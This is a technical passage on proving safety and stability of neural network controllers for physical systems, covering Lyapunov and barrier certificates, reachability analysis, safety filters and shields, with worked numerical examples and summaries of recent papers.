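Here g is the closed loop, and κ is the smallest fraction by which V must fall at each step. To see why this is enough, take any state in the box with V(x) < ρ. The next state is also in the box with V below ρ, so the same argument applies to it. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero. If V is continuous and positive everywhere in the box except at the target, the state converges to the target. The proof needs g(x) to stay in the box because V could also be below ρ outside it, where the verifier has checked nothing.

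For the two-neuron policy, we can use the box from −6 to 6, V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.01 and ρ = 4.5. The condition is then that F(x) = |g(x)| − 0.99|x| must not be positive when |x| < 4.5. By symmetry, we only need to consider positive states. Between 0 and 3, the first neuron is active and the second may be active or inactive. The linear upper bound on ReLU(x − 1) over this interval is 2x/3, so the next state is at most 0.2x + 0.667x = 0.867x, and F(x) is at most −0.123x. The same calculation for the interval from 0 to 6 gives an upper bound of 1.033x on the next state, which is too loose, so the verifier has to split that interval.

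| Interval | Upper bound on F | Smallest V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.26 | 0 | Split at 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | V falls |
| 3 to 6 | 0.26 | 3 | Split at 4.5 |
| 3 to 4.5 | −0.055 | 3 | V falls |
| 4.5 to 6 | 0.26 | 4.5 | Outside the level set |

From states below 4.5, the next state is at most 4.4, so the state stays in the box. Together with their mirror images, the three accepted intervals prove that every run starting within 4.5 of the target converges to it. The policy succeeds from anywhere within 5, but near 5 the state falls by less than 1% per step, so with κ = 0.01 the largest level any verifier could prove is 4.76.

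F is exactly zero at the target, but the verifier accepts only strict inequalities, so Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of one millionth in an example. In continuous time, they leave out a small set V(x) < c₁ around the target and use a theorem from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025), which shows that every run from a larger level set enters the small one in finite time and stays there. Because continuous time has no "next state", the theorem also requires that the state never moves outwards through a face of the box where that face meets the larger level set.

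### Disturbances, limits and contraction

With a disturbance w, the verifier treats w as a further input and checks all combinations of state and disturbance. V may now rise slightly, and the condition becomes V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) never exceeds some number v. If v/κ ≤ ρ, the level set is still invariant, because (1 − κ)ρ + v is then at most ρ. For the small plant with |w| ≤ 0.1, we can choose ψ(w) = |w|. The best κ is about 0.022, and it gives ρ = 4.5. No controller can guarantee recovery from beyond this point, so the certified region is as large as possible. The search is larger than without a disturbance, because each disturbance variable adds a dimension to the box.

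Barrier functions lead to the same kind of check. Li and colleagues define the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0 and require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh(x) throughout that set. This lets h fall quickly well inside the set but not at all on the boundary, where h is zero. Some verifiers, including the one in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), use bound propagation specifically for barrier functions. According to Li and colleagues, such methods work well for the type of certificate they were designed for but are harder to transfer to others.

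A drone that has to follow a moving reference needs more than convergence to one fixed target. A more useful property is contraction, which means that any two runs get closer together. Under the two-neuron policy, runs at 3 and 3.1 go to 2.6 and 2.72, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.12 even though both converge to zero. But contraction can use other ways of measuring distance, called metrics. If every small displacement at x has the weight 1/(5 − |x|)², the distance between the two runs falls from 0.0263 to 0.0219. In this metric, the distance between any two runs within 5 of the target falls by at least a sixth at every step.

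Such a metric is hard to find by hand in many dimensions. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a neural network to represent the metric, together with the policy. Contraction requires that a certain matrix have no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. Harapanahalli et al. use bound propagation to compute an interval for each entry of a matrix and include the result in the training loss.

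How one writes the matrix makes a surprising difference. In one dimension, the condition says that either of these two expressions is never positive:

- 2θ²J + 2θr + 2cθ²
- 2θ(r + θ(J + c))

The two expressions are equal, as multiplying out the second shows. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between 0.5 and 1, r between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1, and c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the first expression between −5.75 and 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction, and the second between −5 and 0, which does. The first bound is looser because θ appears more often in that expression, and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate unknown.

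The second obstacle is the number of matrices to check. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, so there are 2^100 combinations of upper and lower limits, more than 10^30. Harapanahalli and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that checking 2^10 = 1,024 of these matrices is enough. Their training took under ten minutes, not counting compilation, and produced a policy, a metric and a ten-dimensional box in which the loop provably contracts.

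However, the box is not necessarily invariant. Under the theorem, two runs are guaranteed to approach each other only while both runs, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the box, so a separate proof must show that the drone stays there. Li and colleagues first prove that a level set is invariant, then check contraction on it. Their check covers pairs of nearby states, so it needs twice as many axes.

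### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, such as a box around the latest measurement, and computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in after one step. It then repeats the computation from that new set. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools use over-approximations, which contain every reachable state and often some unreachable ones. If none of the sets up to step T contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe for T steps.

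Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the excess can grow. Suppose the small plant starts between 0.5 and 0.7, and a simple tool bounds the policy's output and the plant's response separately. The tool finds that the input lies between −0.7 and −0.5. It then combines the lowest state with the lowest input and the highest state with the highest input, although the policy never produces these combinations.

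| Step | True range of states | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.14 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.028 | −0.46 to 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.004 to 0.0056 | −1.06 to 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.0008 to 0.0011 | −2.27 to 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.0002 to 0.0002 | −3.73 to 3.74 |
| 6 | below 0.0001 | −5.47 to 5.49 |

The closed loop shrinks the true range of states by a factor of five per step, while the computed range at first grows by a factor of 2.2. After six steps, the computed range includes states from which no controller could recover.

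Boxes cause a second kind of excess, called the wrapping effect. If a system with two state variables only rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of possible states keeps its size. But an upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. Replacing the set with such a box at every step makes it 32 times as wide after ten steps.

Both problems shrink if the tool tracks how the variables depend on each other. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents a set by a Taylor model, which is a formula in the starting state plus a small interval for what the formula leaves out. In the example, the starting state is 0.6 + 0.1z, with z between −1 and 1. The policy's output is −0.6 − 0.1z, and adding it to 1.2 times the state gives 0.12 + 0.02z, which is the true range from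 0.1 to 0.14. For a nonlinear plant, Shen and Chou use Taylor models throughout the loop, with linear bound propagation supplying the formula for the network. They note that earlier tools typically converted the sets to plain intervals before passing them to the network, which loses the dependence.

On a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, the method was about 100 times faster than propagating bounds through all steps jointly, but it gave slightly larger sets. A faster, purely interval-based tool returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases on a quadrotor. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight pieces cut the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6, while the computation time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

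Even so, the sets can grow too large over long horizons. Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a neural quadrotor controller to five times its original length, and 42% of the runs ended in infinitely large sets. In the remaining runs, the computed volumes were typically 19 times those from dense sampling. Splitting the starting ranges of the three angles reduced the ratio to about 6 and the failures to 24%. The ratios probably overstate the excess somewhat, because sampling never finds the whole reachable set.

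A result for T steps does not cover step T + 1. A tool can sometimes extend the result to all later steps by showing that a later set lies inside an earlier one. This would work for the range from −4 to 4, which is invariant under the two-neuron policy, but a tool that used separate bounds would compute −5.8 to 5.8 for the next step, so the check would fail. This is another reason to want tight sets, even if the horizon is short.

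Developers compare reachability tools in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. Shen and Chou cite the 2024 round for examples of methods that can handle networks in closed loop but mostly run offline, after training. Verification at that stage is too late to guide training, and a controller that fails must be retrained.

### When the model of the plant is a network

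Most of these proofs assume known dynamics. In model-based reinforcement learning, the dynamics model may be a learned network, so a proof may cover only that network and not the plant.

Shen and Chou train such networks for pushing a T-shaped object across a table and for flying a quadrotor. They add a term to the prediction error that grows with the width of the computed reachable sets. The networks predict almost as well as without this term, and their sets are much smaller. Rewarding small sets can make a model less accurate, though. In the small plant with fixed inputs, each step multiplies the width of a set by the coefficient a, so the extra term favours a coefficient that is too low, although the prediction error works against this. In tests with 1,000 starting sets, simulated runs of the true dynamics stayed close to the computed sets, but this does not prove that other runs would.

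Shen and Chou write that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". An error in those dynamics can matter from the first step. Suppose the small plant's true coefficient is 1.2, a model of it uses 1.15, and the state starts between 3 and 3.1. With u = −1, the model's exact reachable set is 2.45 to 2.565, but the plant's next state lies between 2.6 and 2.72, entirely outside that set. Adding an error margin of 0.155 on both sides would make the set valid for this step, but the margin has to be known. Shen and Chou suggest calibrated error bounds, for instance from conformal prediction, whose basic form is valid only on average.

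Their planner computes reachable sets for many candidate plans and looks for the plan with the lowest cost. It adds a penalty to a plan's cost when a set breaks a limit, so it can still choose a plan that violates the limit if the task cost is low enough. Unlike the method of Koller and colleagues, it does not require plans to end where a fallback controller works, so a safe plan now does not ensure that there will be one at the next step. In simulation, planning with reachable sets and specially trained models succeeded more often under large disturbances than ordinary planning with ordinary models. On a real robot arm, the planner made about ten plans per second while pushing the T-shaped object, in a test the researchers describe as qualitative.

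*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) represents the plant as a neural network and trains policies that a verifier can prove safe over a finite horizon. These proofs apply to a real plant only if the network describes it exactly or the proof includes a bound on the network's error.

Hu and colleagues include such a bound for a more restricted kind of model. They assume that the plant obeys

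dx/dt = A·Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and the matrix A contains unknown coefficients. For a pendulum, the list contains the angular speed, the sine of the angle and the torque, with the angle itself as a redundant entry. An experiment records states, inputs and noisy rates of change, and least squares gives an estimate of A. At any new state, the estimated rate of change is a weighted sum of the recorded ones. If q(x) is the vector of these weights under the policy, noise in the recordings affects the estimate in proportion to q(x).

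The certificate has to work for every A that is consistent with the data, given a bound Δ on the noise. Let f̂(x) be the estimated rate of change and ∇V(x) the gradient of V. Hu and colleagues prove that it is enough if

2∇V(x)·f̂(x) + α|Δᵀ∇V(x)|² + |q(x)|²/α < 0

for some positive number α and every x in the region except the target. The first term is twice the estimated rate of change of V, and the other two allow for the worst possible noise. They come from the inequality 2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for example, the worst effect of the noise is 0.06. Choosing α = 1/3 gives exactly that, while α = 1 gives 0.10. The best α varies with the state, but the condition needs a single value, so the algorithm learns it along with the two networks.

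The test used a simulated pendulum and 50 samples whose errors were at most 0.01. The policy and the Lyapunov function each had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The solver dReal, which uses interval arithmetic and splits boxes, proved the condition for angles up to 3.14 radians and speeds up to 2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the target. The guaranteed region of attraction is a level set inside this box. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the plant and not only to the estimated model. The list Z must contain every function that appears in the true dynamics, so unmodelled dry friction would invalidate the guarantee. The noise bound covers only errors in the recorded data, and the proof assumes no disturbances while the controller is running.

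More data do not make the result stronger, because Hu and colleagues bound the noise of all T samples together, and this bound grows with √T. If each measurement can be off by 0.01, all of them could be off by that much in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the error. The condition became harder to satisfy with more samples, although they still obtained certificates with up to 1,000. Gaussian-process bounds do improve with data because they assume random noise.

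The proof is weaker near the target. Interval arithmetic cannot show that V decreases there, because V and its rate of change are both close to zero. Hu and colleagues instead linearise the closed loop inside the small ball and bound the remainder by the curvature of the dynamics. They estimate the largest curvature from densely sampled states, which can miss a peak. The samples also come only from the small ball, but the bound must hold on a slightly larger one. In the pendulum example, the true curvature could exceed the sampled maximum about fourfold before the final condition failed, so an error is unlikely to matter. In the magnetic levitation example, the factor is only about 1.5. Computing guaranteed bounds on the curvature over the larger ball would remove the problem.

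### The dimensions reached so far

The table lists the systems by number of state variables. Hu and colleagues do not report verification times. The results do not show whether the loops for the two largest systems contained a network.

| System | State variables | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | Policy and V, 50 neurons each | Convergence for all coefficients consistent with noisy data | Not reported |
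| Lorenz system and levitated ball (Hu and colleagues) | 3 | Policy and V, 80 neurons each | Convergence, with coefficients from noise-free data | Not reported |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Policy and certificate | Verification of given dynamics | A fifth of the time after counterexample training |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Policy and metric | Contraction in a box, for given dynamics | Under 10 minutes, including training |
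| Arm with ten joints (Shen and Chou) | 40 | Not specified | Reachable sets for 1 second | 0.05 seconds |
| Six coupled quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 | Not specified | Reachable sets for 2 seconds | 0.20 seconds |

The proofs in the table differ a lot in strength, so their computation times alone don't show how well verification scales. Researchers in this field often expect it to scale with faster graphics processors and with networks trained to be verifiable. The last row gives some support for this, since the computation for six quadrotors took only 0.20 seconds, against 0.14 for one. But the quadrotors' starting positions and speeds varied by only 0.05, and the sets cover two seconds of flight, while the pendulum proof covers almost every angle and has no time limit. To prove the same for 72 state variables, a verifier that halved the range of each variable just once would have to check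 2^72 boxes, more than 10^21.

The tightness of the computed ranges also depends on the structure of the plant. For the six quadrotors, which interact only through a weak pull towards the centre of the swarm, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones. For the arm, where every joint moves all the later ones, the ranges for the tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios only to 1.5 and 1.4. Shen and Chou conclude that the method can scale to moderately high dimensions, but that tightness increasingly depends on the structure of the system.

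Training for verifiability probably helps more than hardware does, because it changes which networks the verifier has to check. Worst-case theorems have little bearing on networks that an algorithm has selected for being easy to bound. However, the measured gain is modest. If a verifier has to cut each axis into four parts, a fivefold speed-up lets it handle about one more state variable in the same time. Harapanahalli and colleagues gained much more by reformulating the condition so that a single check covers the whole box, but the number of matrices still doubles with each added state variable, from 1,024 for ten to about a million for twenty and a trillion for forty.

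We can therefore expect short-horizon reachable sets for larger robots, and certificates for somewhat more than ten state variables, as long as the dynamics are smooth. Contact is harder, and Shen and Chou list both contact and long horizons as open problems. These advances would not improve the error bound of a learned model. A faster proof about a network model still applies only to that model, and extending it to the plant requires measurements and assumptions that faster computation can't provide.

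## Safety filters and controllers with built-in limits

A proof about a neural policy covers one set of weights, so an engineer has to repeat it after every training update. An alternative is to put a small component, called a safety filter, between the policy and the plant. The filter checks each control input from the policy and changes it if it could break a requirement. The proof then concerns only the filter, and the policy can be any network at any stage of training.

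Take the small plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1, no disturbance and a coefficient between 1.15 and 1.25. The requirement is |x| ≤ 4. A controller can keep the state in this set forever, because full correction from x = 4 leads to 1.25 × 4 − 1 = 4 at worst. For positive x, an input is safe if

1.25x + u ≤ 4.

Suppose the network proposes u = +0.5 at x = 3.5. The worst-case next state is then 4.875, which exceeds the limit of 4. The filter makes the smallest sufficient correction, changing the input to u = −0.375, so that the worst-case next state is exactly 4. When the state is within 2.4 of the target, every input passes the test, so the filter changes nothing.

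A filter does not make a bad policy good. If a = 1.2 and the network proposes u = 1 at every step, the filtered state settles at about 3.81 instead of returning to the target.

The guarantee also requires the true coefficient to lie within the assumed range. If a is actually 1.3, the filter's input of −0.375 takes the state from 3.5 to 4.175. Full correction would not have prevented a violation either, because the point of no return is now 3.33. No controller can make |x| ≤ 4 invariant for this plant, so the guarantee is void even though the filter works as designed.

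### Switching among controllers that are all safe

An early method restricted the policy's choices instead of correcting them. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let a learning algorithm switch among a few hand-designed controllers. Each controller lowers the same Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ per step until the system reaches its goal. However the algorithm switches, the system reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is the function's value at the start. The controllers must share one function because alternating between two individually stable controllers can make a system unstable.

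In the small plant, the policies u = −x and u = −0.5x, both clipped to the allowed input range, can share V(x) = |x|. Each policy brings the state closer to zero whenever |x| < 4, for every coefficient in the plant's range. Switching between them, even at random, therefore also brings the state to zero from there.

Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly and has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Their L is the energy the pendulum still needs. Two of their controllers always push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half, so both always add energy. Once the pendulum has enough, the motor switches off and the pendulum swings upright by itself. They compared four sets of controllers, with 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each.

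| Controllers available to the learner | Guarantee of reaching the goal | Success in first 10 test trials | Average time in last 1,000 test trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | Every trial | 100% | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | Learning trials only, given enough time | 96% | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque either way | None | 82.4% | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque either way, plus a linear controller near the top | None | 50.4% | 18.7 s |

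With the full guarantee, the longest test trial took 35.2 seconds, while each of the other sets had test trials that reached the 900-second time limit. After training, however, the learner with the full guarantee was 12% slower than the last one in the table. The faster policies sometimes push against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner, which the Lyapunov condition forbids because it briefly removes energy.

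### Four ways to check an input

A barrier-function filter uses a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. It accepts an input only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. For the upper limit in the small plant, h(x) = 4 − x is the distance left to the limit. With η = 1, the state may use up all of this distance in one step, which gives the test from the start of this section. With η = 0.5, it may use up only half, so the highest input at x = 3.5 is −0.625 instead of −0.375. At x = 2, the highest input is 0.5, although even u = 1 would be harmless. A smaller η makes the state approach the limit more gently, at the price of more corrections.

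At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, with one variable per actuator, to find the accepted input closest to the proposed one. If h is linear and the next state depends linearly on the input, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

A predictive filter plans N steps ahead. Like the planner of Koller and colleagues, it requires every plan to end in a terminal set where a known controller is safe, but it leaves the task to the policy. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the filter picks the valid plan whose first input is closest to the policy's proposed input.

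The engineer then needs to find an invariant set only for a small region, because planning extends it. Suppose the terminal set of the small plant is |x| ≤ 1 and later inputs in a plan may depend on later states. Five-step plans exist starting from states within 3.02 of the target, ten-step plans within 3.68 and twenty-step plans within 3.97. At x = 3.5, a five-step filter has no valid plan, a ten-step filter changes an input of +0.5 to −0.78, and a twenty-step filter changes it to −0.42.

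Longer plans take more computation. For a cart with a pole, Yin and colleagues count about 2.2 million arithmetic operations per step for a predictive filter, against 87,000 for a neural network that does the same job. Two million operations are few for a modern processor, so the greater problem for a machine with a fixed control rate is probably a solver that needs an unpredictable number of iterations.

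A shield uses a table instead of an optimisation. The engineer divides the states into cells, allows a finite list of inputs, and works out which cells each input could lead to. An algorithm then deletes every cell where each input could lead outside the remaining cells, and repeats this until no more cells are deleted. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, for requirements written in temporal logic. If a requirement depends on earlier steps, such as resting a motor after three steps at full power, the table also includes a counter.

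Suppose the small plant's state range is divided into cells of width 1 and the available inputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Only −1 is safe throughout the cell from 3 to 4, so the shield applies full correction at x = 3.5. At x = 2.1 it rejects +0.5 because that input would be unsafe at the upper end of the cell. Smaller cells reduce this unnecessary caution, but high-dimensional systems need too many of them, as with the grid of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

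The simplest design switches to a fallback controller. The filter accepts a proposed input if every plausible next state lies in the region where the fallback is safe, and otherwise applies the fallback's input. With the two-neuron policy as the fallback, the small plant receives the input −1 at x = 3.5. SOOPER similarly switches to a cautious policy, but uses a cost budget instead of a region to decide when.

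| Design | Condition for safety, under every plausible plant | Input at x = 3.5 | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, η = 1 | Every state in the set has an input that meets the barrier condition | −0.375 | Optimisation with one variable per actuator |
| Predictive filter, 20 steps | A valid first plan exists, and a known controller is safe in the terminal set | −0.42 | Optimisation with at least 20 variables per actuator |
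| Shield, cells of width 1 | The table contains every possible transition | −1 | Table lookup |
| Fallback switching | The fallback never leaves its region | −1 | Test of the next state, and the fallback's input |

### A barrier filter with a learned model

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines a barrier filter with a Gaussian process. As in the algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the Gaussian process learns the error of a rough model, but here only as a function of the state. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst error within k standard deviations of the estimate, so it becomes less restrictive as data narrow that range. If no input meets the condition, the filter picks the one that violates it least.

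By the paper's theorem, the safe set is invariant with probability at least 1 − δ if the filter can always meet the condition in that set. The paper uses k = 2 as an example for 95% confidence, but this confidence level again holds for each state separately rather than for all states jointly.

The theorem also covers filters that sometimes fall short. If the largest shortfall is ε, the slightly larger set h ≥ −ε/η is invariant, provided that the shortfall is also at most ε throughout that larger set. This condition can fail when the actuator is weak. In the small plant with a = 1.3, the shortfall is 0.2 at x = 4, so with η = 1 the larger set would be |x| ≤ 4.2. But at x = 4.2 the shortfall is 0.46, and the state keeps growing.

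In the first experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the rough model overstated its mass and length by 40% each. Cheng and colleagues trained policies using two model-free algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, with and without the filter. The filter kept the pendulum within the safe range throughout training, and both algorithms learned much faster with it. The pendulum went far outside the range when the filter was not used.

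These results go beyond what the theorem covers. The effect of the torque is inversely proportional to the mass times the square of the length, so the torque had 2.7 times the effect that the rough model assumed. This error depends on the input, but the Gaussian process represents only errors that depend on the state. The motor could also accelerate the pendulum about three times as hard as gravity could, which made it easy to keep the pendulum in the safe set.

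In the second experiment, the algorithms controlled the fourth of five simulated cars in a line, and the filter enforced a gap of 2 metres. The filter's model left out the car's drag and was inaccurate about the neighbouring drivers. The filtered car kept the gap throughout training, while almost all trials without a filter had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy, but its filtered version still caused no violations.

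### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter can correct different proposals to the same action. At x = 3.5, the small plant receives −0.375 whether the network's proposal is −0.2, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the same in each case, so training does not favor safe proposals. The trained policy may therefore be unsafe without the filter.

Cheng and colleagues avoid this by learning from the inputs the plant actually received. A second network learns the sum of all past corrections, and the next round of training starts from the corrected policy. In sample runs of the pendulum, the first policy left the pendulum at the edge of the safe range, held there only by the filter. By the end of training, the policy brought the pendulum upright and the filter had nothing to correct.

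*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the size of each correction from the reward. In the example, proposing +0.5 would reduce the reward by 0.875. The policy learns from its own proposals and this reduced reward, while the model of the plant learns from the corrected inputs.

The model would be badly wrong if it learned from the proposed inputs instead of the corrected ones. With a = 1.2, the corrected input takes the small plant from 3.5 to 3.825. If the data recorded the proposed input of +0.5 instead, the estimate of a would be (3.825 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.95, which describes a plant that returns to the target without any control.

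Neither remedy proves that the policy is safe without the filter. A filter that never intervened in trials may still be needed in a rare state, so an engineer who relies on its guarantee has to leave it in place. The policy's dependence on the filter then matters mainly when the filter can fail, for example because the solver finds no solution in time.

### Policies that meet a limit whatever their weights

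A projection layer builds the filter into the policy as a final layer that maps the network's raw output to the nearest permitted input, so the policy respects the limit whatever its weights. In the small plant, this layer clips the output at the smaller of 4 − 1.25x and 1, and at the corresponding lower limit. Training can pass gradients through the layer, but where it clips, the gradient is zero because small changes to the weights don't change the layer's output.

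With one actuator, the network can simply choose a fraction s between 0 and 1 instead, which is then rescaled to the permitted range. At x = 3.5 this range runs from −1 to −0.375, so s = 0.5 gives −0.6875. Rescaling keeps the gradient from disappearing at the limit. Both versions exclude some inputs that are safe for the true plant but not for every plausible one. If the true plant has a = 1.2, for example, any input up to −0.2 would be safe at x = 3.5.

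Model predictive control can also serve as the policy. It keeps its plans within the limits whatever cost it minimises, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can adjust the cost without changing the limits. Sébastien Gros and Mario Zanon showed that, under suitable conditions, a controller with a wrong model can still produce the optimal policy if its cost compensates for the error. Airaldi's thesis develops methods of this kind.

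In a one-step example for the small plant, with the limits ignored, the controller should minimise x(t+1)² + 0.1u². With the true coefficient of 1.2, the best input is −1.2x/1.1. With a model that uses 1.15 and a weight ρ on u², the controller applies −1.15x/(1 + ρ). Lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.054 makes the two inputs equal at every state, so learning can correct the controller's behaviour even if the model stays wrong.

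Changing the cost function does not correct the constraints, however. At x = 3.5, a controller that predicts with a coefficient of 1.15 accepts any input up to −0.025, and an input of −0.025 takes the true plant to 4.175. The guarantee holds only if the constraints cover the whole range of coefficients and learning cannot loosen them. The controller also has to solve its optimisation problem at every step of both training and operation.

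Other designs make every choice of weights stable. Suppose a = 1.2 exactly and the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size. Let u = −x + v, where v is the output of a network, so that

x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + v(t) + w(t).

The controller knows x and v, so it can calculate the last disturbance as w(t−1) = x(t) − 0.2x(t−1) − v(t−1). The network receives only the last few disturbances, which its outputs cannot affect, so it cannot create an unstable feedback loop. If the network outputs zero when its inputs are zero, the state converges to the target once the disturbances stop. For linear systems, a classical result called the Youla parametrisation shows that every stabilising linear controller has an equivalent form of this kind.

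The drawback of this design is a smaller operating range. If it limits v to 0.3 in size, a run that starts within 0.5 of the target stays within 0.5, and u never exceeds 0.8, whereas the guarantee for the two-neuron policy extended several units from the target.

Model error also brings back the feedback that the design removed. If a is between 1.15 and 1.25, the calculated disturbance can be off by up to 0.05|x|, so the network's output can affect its later inputs. The loop is still stable if the network amplifies its largest recent input by a factor of less than 15, but this condition restricts which weights can be used.

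### Finding the safe set

A filter needs a set of states from which safety is still possible, and this set is usually smaller than the set of states that meet the limit. For example, a cart that moves at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the end of its track and moving towards it, it is still within its position limit but cannot stop in time. A filter that checked only the position would intervene too late.

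Cheng and colleagues write that being given a valid safe set is a significant assumption and that computing one is difficult. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an exact method that determines, for every state, whether any controller can avoid failure. According to Yin and colleagues, its computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while barrier functions require considerable manual effort and restrictive assumptions.

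Predictive filters need only a small terminal set, but they have to solve a larger problem online. They also treat a state as unsafe if the plant cannot reach the terminal set from it in N steps, even if the plant could stay safe some other way. Another option is to learn the filter, as with the neural barrier functions that verifiers check, but a learned filter is itself unproved until someone has checked it.

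Yin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a quadratic program. It has the form of a predictive filter, but training sets its constraints directly instead of deriving them from a model. In their experiments it had 4 variables and 30 constraints, and about 60,000 operations per step were enough for the cart with a pole. They tested it on actions proposed by a linear controller with added noise, over 100 episodes per setting. In the noisiest test of balancing the pole, the system broke a limit in 85% of time steps without a filter, 9.6% with a neural network filter, and none with the learned program. An ordinary predictive filter failed in this test because its solver found no valid plan.

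The ordinary filter also failed on a simple linear plant in the noisiest setting. With an exact model, a valid terminal set and no disturbance, a predictive filter should not fail after a valid start, because the rest of its previous plan remains available. The comparison therefore probably shows a weakness in that implementation rather than in predictive filters in general.

For plants with linear dynamics, Yin and colleagues give a certificate for the learned program. They formulate a search over all states in a safe set, and all proposals, for a case where the filtered input leads outside the set, and a convex relaxation can prove that no such case exists. The proof requires a model because it uses the plant's matrices, although training the filter does not. The proof also assumes that the solver runs to convergence, whereas the low operation count relies on stopping early, for example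 after ten iterations. The search omits states where the learned constraints contradict each other, so the engineer has to rule these out separately. The filter had zero violations in tests on the cart with a pole, but the certificate does not cover that system because it is nonlinear.

### Learning a filter from an uncertain model

Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm of Eisele and colleagues, learns the policy, the filter and an ensemble model of the plant. The designer specifies which states count as failures and provides some initial data. The algorithm trains the filter only on model rollouts, so mistakes during this training do no damage. Since the model may be wrong where data are scarce, the filter has to avoid uncertain regions as well as failures. The policy then collects real data with the filter active, which improves the model and shrinks the uncertain regions, so the next filter can be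 less restrictive.

At each state, the filter divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary and permits those on one side. A vector with a length between 0 and 1 describes the boundary. Its direction shows which side is safe, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. With a single input between −1 and 1, a vector of −0.6875 permits inputs up to −0.375, as in the example at x = 3.5. Eisele and colleagues also tried learning the parameters of the boundary directly, but this did not produce a reliable filter.

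The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step in the safe and certain region. Leaving the region ends the rollout with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for the discount factor used, γ = 0.99. A small penalty on the length of the vector discourages unnecessary restrictions. Without this penalty, the filter was still safe but the policy performed worse.

If Q is the expected discounted reward from some state, leaving aside the penalty on length, the average time until the system leaves the region is at least

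log((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2) / log γ.

For Q = 50, this gives about 138 steps. However, the bound is on an average, and it applies to the true Q in the learned model, which the algorithm only estimates.

In the first test, a cart balancing a pole had to travel close to the end of its track without dropping the pole or going too far. In the second, a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and 6 inputs had to keep its body within limits on height and tilt. The walker cannot limit its height once it is in the air, so a jump can make breaking the height limit unavoidable before the walker leaves the ground. The filter therefore has to intervene early.

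Across ten random seeds, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed on the cart. On both the cart and the walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with. One of these, PPO-Lagrangian, tunes a penalty to limit expected cost. Dyna-SAuR performed better than it on the cart and about equally well on the walker. A model-based method with no safety mechanism earned higher returns on both tasks.

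These failure counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected these data with a stabilising controller, adding noise and replacing every second input with a random one, and enforced no safety limits. Other methods that could not use recorded data had an uncounted warm-up of the same length, so the comparison between methods is fair. But a real walker would have to survive those 4 million steps, or the data would have to come from a simulator or from machines already in use. Dyna-SAuR therefore greatly reduces failures after an initial phase that may itself be dangerous.

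How conservative the filter is also affects what the algorithm can learn. On the cart, the region of low model uncertainty started far from the goal and grew until the policy could reach the goal. On the walker, performance was good but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider the region's slow expansion in high dimensions a limitation of the method, and they suggest choosing experiments specifically to improve the model.

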